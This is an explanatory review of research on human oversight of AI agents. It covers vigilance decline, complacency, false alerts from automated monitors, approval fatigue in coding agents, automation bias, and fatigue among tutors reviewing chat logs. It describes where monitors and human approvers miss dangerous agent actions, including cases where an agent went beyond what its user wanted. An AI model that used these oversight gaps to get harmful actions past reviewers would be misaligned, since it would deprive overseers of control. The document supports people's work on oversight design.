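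Both measures require someone to know which actions were bad. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To identify unfair outputs, an organisation first has to choose a standard of fairness, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

### What changes during a long watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of the two measures changes during a watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became stricter about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they lost sensitivity. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he compared, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to judge each one against a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

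Some of the measured losses in sensitivity may be artefacts. An overseer who raises no false alarms in her first hour can't raise fewer in her third. If she becomes stricter about what she reports, only her hits can fall, and the formula counts this as lost sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016, supporting it with an experiment in which people watched for the names of four-legged animals. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in either sensitivity or strictness. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that rejecting sensitivity losses altogether goes too far.

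A newer method makes the signal easier or harder to see from trial to trial and plots how often people report it at each strength. The resulting S-shaped curve can change in several ways:

- Lower sensitivity makes the curve flatter.
- A stricter threshold moves it sideways, so that people need a stronger signal before they respond.
- Lapses, when the mind is off the task altogether, lower the top of the curve, because people miss even obvious signals.

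McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 356 people, who judged the distance between two small dots 40 times a minute against a noisy background. The researchers chose the pace and noise to encourage losses of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence of stricter thresholds and more lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity.

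In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did 900 trials in 18 minutes. Between the first and last blocks, d′, a measure of how well people tell signals from non-signals, fell by about 1.1 standard deviations, but by only 0.4 among people who received regular feedback. The experiment used the traditional formulas, which can't distinguish lapses of attention from a failure to tell the signals apart, so the drop could reflect either. In nearly all of this research, people come to require stronger evidence before reporting a signal, so that is the safest change to expect in an overseer.

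### Depletion, boredom and mind wandering

According to resource depletion theory, watching is hard work and drains a limited supply of attention. The theory fits Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity suffered when events came fast and the task loaded memory, as well as the many reports that people find monitoring stressful. McCarley and colleagues think their results challenge it, because sensitivity held up in a task they had designed to be demanding.

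Rivals to depletion theories hold that people still have the capacity to pay attention but use it for something else. In one version, people's control over their attention slips and it drifts to private thoughts. In another, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, and a display on which nothing happens seems less worthwhile. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. This is hard to explain if performance declines because capacity has run out, since caring more about a task should not restore it. A defender of depletion could answer that the capacity never fully ran out and that motivated people draw on what is left.

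*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) measured mind wandering in people supervising automation. Sixteen volunteers watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles and stepped in when it chose the wrong side. About every two minutes, they reported where their attention had been. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of their reports in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. When their minds had wandered, they rated the work as less demanding and their pupils were narrower, which suggests they had disengaged rather than worn themselves out.

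Each volunteer did the task twice, once with an autopilot that made mistakes at 40% of the obstacles and once with one that did so at 7%. The researchers expected volunteers' minds to wander more with the reliable autopilot, but found no significant difference. With only sixteen people, they could have missed a modest one. Still, an overseer's mind may wander even when she knows that the system often fails.

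Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case of declining attention, and AI oversight offers some support for their view. A developer answering questions from six agents at once works under conditions close to those in which depletion is most plausible, while a person watching one dependable agent is much more likely to be bored.

### Complacency with reliable systems

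Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the first experimental evidence of it, which Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993. Non-pilots flew a simulated aircraft, doing a tracking task and a fuel task by hand while automation monitored the engines and sometimes failed. They caught over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves, but far fewer when the automation did. The effect disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

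Complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a shift of attention towards a person's own tasks, and report that it is greatest when the automation's reliability is high and constant. In eye-tracking studies, people who missed failures had looked at the automated display less often, which supports this account. Moving the display to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency, which affects experts as well as novices.

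A developer who writes code while an agent works in another window and a manager who approves an agent's purchases between meetings are in much the same position as Parasuraman's volunteers. The tutors who read chat logs also had teaching and marking to do, but they had no other task on the screen while they read a log. They may have been less prone to complacency during a review, though possibly more prone to boredom.

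Skipping checks can also be sensible. Suppose checking a run takes five minutes, and one run in 500 contains an error that would take ten hours to repair. Checking all 500 would take about 42 hours to save ten. If the repair would take 100 hours, checking every run would save time overall. A missed error doesn't by itself show that the overseer was complacent, so some researchers compare how often people check with an estimate of how often they should. For a new AI system, nobody may know the error rate well enough to make that estimate.

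Incident reports have a similar weakness. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of aviation reports to NASA in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. The reports show what went wrong on flights that had incidents, but pilots may have relied on automation just as heavily on thousands of uneventful flights.

### From displays to traces

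The studies so far come from laboratories and aviation, where the work differs from reading an AI system's records. Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, but a bad command stays in the log, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. An auditor can also set her own pace, stop and go back, so a short lapse does less harm than it would for a radar operator or a driver. An overseer watching a fast agent live, with text scrolling off the screen, is closer to the radar operator.

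Auditors also judge meaning rather than brightness or size. Studies of this "cognitive" monitoring conflict on how performance changes over time. One 1984 experiment even found that detection improved over time when the rule for spotting a signal was complicated. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people four three-digit readings for a second and a half and asked them to judge whether the average was high enough to report. Between the first and last four minutes, participants lapsed more often but estimated the averages more precisely, and these changes partly cancelled out.

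That session was short, and a fifth of the trials contained a signal, which is hundreds of times the failure rate that an overseer of a good agent would see. The rarity effect is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in luggage searches where people had to inspect each image themselves. As harmless traces accumulate, an auditor probably becomes more reluctant to flag anything, and her attention probably lapses more as the hours pass. There is much less reason to expect her to lose the ability to recognise a bad action that she reads properly. Nobody appears to have tested this with professional auditors.

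### Why automatic alerts may not help

One remedy is to have software monitor the AI system and alert a person only when something looks wrong, but most of the alerts may be false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and the monitor detects 90% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The overseer then gets about 109 alerts, 9 for bad actions and about 100 for harmless ones.

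The monitor helps the reviewer, who now reads 109 items instead of 10,000, with about one in 12 bad instead of one in 1,000. But most of the items are still harmless. The chance that ten alerts in a row are all false is about 42%, so she will often go through a long run without finding anything. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 bad actions, and she never sees the other one. If the long runs of false alerts make her dismiss four in ten real ones, only about 5 of the 10 bad actions are caught.

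Catching more bad actions barely changes the share of alerts that are false. A monitor that caught 99% of bad actions would still produce about 10 false alerts for every real one. But cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alerts for every 9 real ones.

Real monitors trade one kind of error for the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that judges its coding agent's actions in place of a human approver. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has blocked. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Applied to the same imaginary 10,000 actions, the rates give:

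| Monitor | Bad actions missed | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 9 | 849 | 1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 8 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage removes over 800 false alerts and adds about one missed action, though 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Anthropic's system also avoids sending most alerts to a person. It blocks the action and lets the agent try another approach, and it involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry without requiring anyone's attention.

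Staff in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks for intrusions, have long had to find rare attacks among many false alarms. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed and surveyed such staff, who described most of their alarms as false. Many were what the researchers call benign triggers, alarms that correctly detect the behaviour they were built to detect when that behaviour has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. The study recorded analysts' opinions of their alarms but did not measure how many attacks they miss because of the false ones.

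Agents' actions can also be ambiguous. A command that deletes 40 files is alarming or routine depending on whether the user asked for it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A human reviewer could not settle the question of consent with a stricter rule about deletions either.

### Approval fatigue

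A person who must approve each action makes more decisions than one who responds to alerts, and most of those decisions are easy. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they accepted 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests deserve approval. If 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Suppose two developers each approve 97% of these requests and refuse the other 30. One refuses 9 of the 10 bad requests along with 21 harmless ones, while the other clicks at random and most likely refuses none of the bad ones.

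Anthropic points out that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, against 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they read some of what they approve. The gap doesn't show that they neglect the individual requests, since people reject plans for reasons of taste or scope that seldom apply to a command that lists files. The 97% approval rate for requests also leaves out every action that a user's settings allowed without asking. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

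An experiment in the August article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

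The commands were plainly dangerous, which puts them at the top end of the S-shaped curve, so the many misses suggest lapses rather than difficulty. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

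Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate their d′ or c. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, d′ would be only 0.8. If they refused one in 1,000, it would be 2.0, and most of the problem would be extreme reluctance to say no. The testers also worked in a test environment where a disaster would not have harmed them, and a developer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison. It conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

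Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how approvals vary. If an overseer spends no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, or doesn't ask for more information when the stakes are higher, her attention has probably slipped. A falling refusal rate is harder to interpret because the agent may have improved. Planting errors and seeing whether she catches them is a more direct test.

Some users turn off approval prompts. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% by a user's 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They have moved from approving each action ("in the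 loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). This kind of oversight depends on how many of the agent's errors they notice in time, which counts of interruptions don't measure.

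## Judging with the machine's verdict already in view

When software flags an agent's action, the person reviewing the flag sees the software's judgment before forming her own. So does an auditor who uses AI to look for failures in another AI system. Suppose an auditor is checking a shopping chatbot, and her software labels one conversation "privacy failure, high risk". She looks for the privacy failure, finds that the chatbot repeated the customer's address, and correctly confirms the label. But because she checked the label rather than the conversation, she doesn't notice that the chatbot also recommended an unsuitable electric heater for a bathroom, which could kill someone.

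### How a suggestion changes the search

Without a suggestion from the machine, a reviewer has to gather evidence to reach an answer. When she is given a suggestion first, she has less reason to look for evidence unless something makes her doubt it. She also tends to look for evidence about the suggested answer, and she stops looking if that answer seems to fit.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In a commission error, a person adopts a wrong suggestion. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Commission errors are easier to study because a researcher can plant a wrong suggestion and count how many people accept it.

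Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to shift toward the first answer they see. It can happen even when they reject that answer. If the software rates a failure "high risk", an auditor who would have rated it "low" on her own may settle on "medium" and feel that she has judged independently.

Experiments support the idea that people search less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. People don't have to trust machines blindly for this to happen. In the maze experiments, they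 also tended to skip checks that took a lot of effort.

### How far people move towards the machine

Researchers often measure anchoring on advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor thinks 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful. Her software's estimate is 30%, and she changes hers to 16%. The weight she gives the software's estimate is (16 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the software, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The measure works only if she gives her own estimate before seeing the software's, which is also a common remedy for anchoring.

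According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI gave the AI's advice 0.54. Moving halfway towards honest, independent advice is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when the advice is wrong and the person can't tell.

In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. This made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied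 less on the AI.

### Wrong advice to trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

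Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the quality of the reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and doctors given a set in which half the recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the cases with errors account for the whole difference, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Doctors in the error-free group also put the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

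That is a large effect on people who had learned about the problem and could have ignored the AI. But automation bias may not explain all of it. A doctor who spotted an error and disregarded the recommendation had to work unaided, while a doctor in the other group had a correct recommendation to rely on. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show how much of the effect came from receiving bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

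An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

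The studies counted different things, so these drops, though much larger, can't be compared directly with the 7% among pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues compared experts' answers with AI advice to their unaided answers, and their 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was good. The mammography figures measure how often people fail when the advice is wrong. An overseer needs both kinds of figure, because her total number of mistakes depends on how often the system errs and how often she follows it.

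### Rejecting advice that is right

People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rates of following incorrect advice in the two samples were 9.0% and 3.9%. The experiment did not test for omission errors.

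In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The fact-checkers who made less effort when the AI was confident also responded too little to its predictions, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

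People can both over-rely on a machine and give it too little weight, because using its advice well is not the same as overseeing it well. Suppose an AI tool is right about 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who accepts every verdict is right 90 times but catches none of the 10 errors. A second reviewer, who overturns 6 of the errors and 12 correct verdicts, is right only 84 times. She has made worse use of the AI's advice, but she is the better overseer if a missed error does much more harm than a mistaken correction.

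The choice of participants also affects an experiment's results. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did work that resembled their jobs, and these included all four studies that found no automation bias. This is some reason to expect professional auditors to do better than online workers. Still, the radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts doing a familiar task, and auditors often have to judge subjects they don't know well.

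### AI help for student auditors

The most direct evidence about auditing comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, by Eunkyu Park and colleagues. In the study, 71 students, most of whom had never done any red teaming, tried to find failures in a simulated shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first.

Three AI agents helped the students. The first suggested messages to send to the shopping assistant, and the student could use, edit or ignore them. When the conversation ended, a second agent, the detector, read it, named any failures it found and gave each a risk level. The third drafted a report. The students made the final decision on what counted as a failure and what to submit.

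| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that students judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Kinds of approach tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

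Thirty students had a higher success rate with AI help, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing with or without it. Each student explored more widely with help, but the class as a whole did not, because at least one student had already tried each kind of approach without AI. With help, more students tried the less obvious approaches, but each student looked for about the same range of failure types.

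The suggestions also influenced what students wrote themselves. Twenty-four said the suggestions helped them think of something new, but six described being drawn into imitating them. One of the six "started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style". These students anchored on a way of working rather than on an answer. If every auditor in a team imitates the same software, the team could lose some of the variety that makes having several auditors worthwhile.

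The rise in success is hard to interpret because the students judged success themselves, and in the assisted half they could see the detector's verdict as they did so. Even among messages written without using a suggestion, they marked 12.9% as successful in that half, against 4.4% in the other. They may have learned from the suggestions, as some of them said. The detector's verdicts may also have helped them notice real failures they would have missed, or led them to count harmless replies as failures. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help, which would separate better attacks from a greater readiness to declare success.

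### What the students accepted

The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted turns. Students recorded the same type of failure as the detector in 264 of those 275 (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

Agreement, like a high approval rate, does not prove error. The study had no independent answer key, so nobody knows how many of the 264 matching labels were wrong.

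The students were also more sceptical of the detector than the 96% suggests. They judged only 51 of the 310 messages successful, so they did not record a success on at least 224 of the 275 turns where the detector had reported a failure. A matching label therefore can't always mean that the student believed a failure had occurred. Some students may have rejected the detector's main conclusion but left its details in place. One student complained that the detector "wanted to over report", while others were grateful for problems it had caught.

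An organisation that relies on such records would get a very different impression from counting the failure labels than from counting the successes, and it could not tell from either count which labels a person had considered.

The unedited reports are easier to explain. Students had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, and leaving a draft unedited gave them more time for the next attempt. They also had no client or reputation to protect. A professional who signs an audit has stronger reasons to read the draft, but she may have hundreds of drafts to read. One student felt closer to the reports written without AI, and said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

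### Auditing the auditing agents

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce, and showed them the students' records. The practitioners thought the auditing agents needed checking, as well as the shopping assistant. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said.

They wanted to know when someone had last updated the agent that suggested messages, and why it proposed one message rather than another. They also worried that its suggestions would be too similar, and that a model used to audit another model might have the same blind spots. That last concern applies to the study itself, because the shopping assistant and all the auditing agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

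An unexamined detector also makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. Suppose an audit in March finds 40 failures and one in June finds 20. If the company changed both its chatbot and its detector in between, the chatbot may be better or the detector may be missing more failures. Someone could run the June detector on the March conversations to find out, but only if the company kept them. Park and colleagues recommend recording which versions of the agents took part, what they wrote, and what the auditor accepted or changed.

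Four people from one industry can't represent the profession, but their demands add to the auditor's workload because she now has to understand a second AI system. If she checks the detector only on the conversations it flags, she will find its false alarms but not the ones it misses.

### Material to reason with

Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to reason with from help that does part of the reasoning for them. They regard the suggested messages mainly as material, because the student still had to choose what to try and interpret the reply. With the detector's labels and the drafted reports, the reasoning was already done and the student only had to review it.

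Their data give the distinction some support. Students wrote 132 of the 310 messages themselves although suggestions were available, but edited only ten of the 160 drafts. However, this difference may come from effort or time pressure, since a new message takes only a sentence or two, while checking and rewriting a report takes minutes that the students didn't have. The detector's judgment that a failure had occurred was the most direct kind of reasoning, yet when it flagged a failure, students usually didn't record a success. Because all three agents were available in the same half of the session, the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

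Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Different groups saw different parts of an AI assistant's work, and the main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well, at 64.0% and 61.5%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

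The clearest harm to people's judgement came from a verdict shown with support for it. An auditor is in this position when a detector gives a label, an explanation and a risk level together. A bare verdict, without reasons or a confidence score, did not significantly harm judgement. Neither did two opposing arguments shown side by side, but these didn't help either.

Written reasons may be especially persuasive when there is no clear standard to check them against. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), screeners followed AI recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when the AI gave a written rationale than when it gave none. This was true of both experts and non-experts. Similarly subjective questions include whether a chatbot's reply is condescending and whether a tutor's hint gives too much away.

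Showing people several AI answers doesn't stop them from anchoring on the first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), online workers saw an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right, but showed no significant gain where it was wrong. They tended to discount the second answer in favor of the first, even when the second was correct.

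An AI that helps people reason through a task can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had an AI split each task into smaller questions, and people answered those it was unsure about. This helped with some kinds of task but not at all with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

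People may also need different help as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, who had more practice, the workers were more accurate without help than before, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. These were online workers rather than auditors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that helps beginners will help specialists.

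### When reviewers know that a machine gave the answer

A wrong suggestion can mislead people whether it comes from a person or a machine. To test whether it matters that the source is a machine, researchers have to keep the suggestion the same and change only its label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

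Each teacher reviewed one student exercise with five answers. They had a list of which answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. They also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. This was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too generous in the other, where the student had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the suggested mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

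Teachers did less to correct an unfairly low suggested mark when they believed it came from AI. Their final marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark when they thought AI had made the suggestion, and 1.38 points when they thought a colleague had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or about 22%.

The label made no detectable difference when the suggestion was generous. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for generous ones.

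The label's effect was small compared with the errors that remained under either label. The harsh mark was 3 points from the fair one, and teachers corrected only about half of that difference on average, even when the mark was attributed to a colleague and they had the list of correct answers in front of them. Anchoring on the suggested mark is a likely reason, but no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so part of the remaining difference may reflect the teachers' own standards.

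Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it was harsh. This explanation is shaky because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so the ratings may partly reflect the decision they had just made.

If the result carries over to hiring, a reviewer would be more likely to let an unfair rejection stand when it came from an AI tool than when it came from a colleague. It may not carry over, because experiments on labels have had conflicting results. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. In another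 study it cites, people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. An organisation could test its own reviewers by giving them the same wrong decisions, some too harsh and some too lenient, under both AI and human labels.

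## Fatigue, monotony and loss of skill over months

The Greek teachers each reviewed one exercise, but an overseer may judge similar cases every week for months. A break can restore attention that slipped during a shift, but it probably does much less for someone who has come to see the whole job as pointless or has lost a skill the job requires. Few researchers have followed overseers long enough to observe either problem. One exception is Faas and colleagues' study of the eight tutors who checked an AI learning assistant throughout a university statistics course.

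### Three months of reading chat logs

One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings and took notes without joining the discussion. In weeks 6 and 12, the tutors attended one-hour workshops, where they reflected on the work individually and then worked in groups of four to sort their experiences by theme. They also filled in four questionnaires over the three months. The researchers did not teach the course, which made it easier for the tutors to criticise the task.

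The tutors found the workload manageable. The assistant handled 2,493 interactions with students during the course, far more than eight people could have watched live, but each tutor had to review only five conversations a week and could largely decide how. Some still found the reading tiring, and one eventually did not want "to read it anymore".

Monotony bothered them more. Six of the eight complained in the first workshop that the task was repetitive, and all eight did in the second. They called it "boring" and "tedious", and two suggested grouping similar conversations so they wouldn't have to keep writing the same feedback.

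The tutors also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. Bad feedback could have made the assistant worse, and students relied on it, so the lecturer reasonably wanted to check the feedback's quality before using it. For the first two months, the feedback changed nothing, and the tutors kept correcting faults that stayed in place. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. As the course went on, they mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings. Faas and colleagues concluded that whether the tutors found the workload tolerable depended more on whether the work seemed worthwhile than on the amount of it.

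Nobody had told the tutors exactly how the assistant should behave. If it gives a stuck student a strong hint, it may be teaching well or doing the student's exercise. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because somebody responsible for the course has to choose the standard.

### What changed in week 9

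After the first workshop, the researchers designed five new features for the tutors' interface and introduced them in week 9, together with a revised version of the assistant.

| Change | What it did | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by criteria such as length | Seven of the eight valued being able to choose more interesting ones |
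| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, where all the tutors could see it | It created "a sense of community", and some wanted to include students |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on the feedback they had written | Welcome, but they wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
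| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Some could respond to a specific mistake directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Followed new instructions based on the tutors' feedback, mainly to explain less and give less revealing hints | It showed that their work could have an effect, but it happened only once |

Choosing conversations and sharing them with colleagues helped most. The tutors were already passing anonymised chats to one another through private channels before anyone designed a feature for it, so peer sharing met an existing need.

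The filter may have a drawback that the study did not examine. A tutor who picks long or unusual conversations may miss short, ordinary ones in which the assistant gives away the answer. Her sample is also a poor basis for estimating how often the assistant fails, because she did not choose it at random.

In week 12, all eight tutors still found the task repetitive and still doubted whether their feedback made a difference. Half said they lacked a clear, shared goal. The researchers attribute the doubts about impact to how the course organised oversight. A better screen can't show tutors the effect of their corrections if they rarely have one.

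The questionnaire results were more mixed than those from the workshops. Between the workshops, mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Only one tutor's rating had risen between weeks 5 and 9, despite a month of practice. But the mastery questions covered clear goals and feedback on performance, and one of the new features was a feedback inbox. The higher ratings therefore don't show that the tutors had become better at spotting bad replies, which nobody measured.

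The tutors called overseeing the assistant boring, but the questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between that work and the tutoring job. The stimulation questions were about whether the work required a lot of thinking, varied skills and solving problems with no obvious answer, and a task can require all of these and still be dull. After the interface changed, stimulation ratings varied more among tutors, which suggests that the changes helped some of them more than others.

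Although the tutors praised peer sharing, all but one rated the task as no more relational afterwards. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors more aware of how much contact they lacked. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because one of the two asked whether the work was likely to affect other people's lives, which the tutors still doubted. Tolerability ratings also fell somewhat, perhaps because the tutors' other duties and their own courses became more demanding towards the end of the semester.

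The study had eight participants, three weeks on the new interface and no comparison group, so it can't show how much any one feature helped. It is much better evidence of what wears overseers down, because the tutors did the task as part of their ordinary jobs and the researchers heard from them every week.

### The "brain fry" survey

A far larger survey, published in March 2026 by the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, covered 1,488 full-time workers in the United States across many occupations, but it gives much less detail about each person. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) defined "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers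 who used AI said they had experienced it. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

The researchers also compared people whose work with AI demanded a lot of oversight with people whose work demanded less. Those with more oversight reported:

- 14% more mental effort
- 12% more mental fatigue
- 19% more information overload

Werner's *'AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers'* describes the first group as people who actively read, interpret and direct what AI agents produce. This includes developers who use coding agents and marketers who edit AI-written advertisements. Brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% among software engineers and IT workers and 6% in legal teams.

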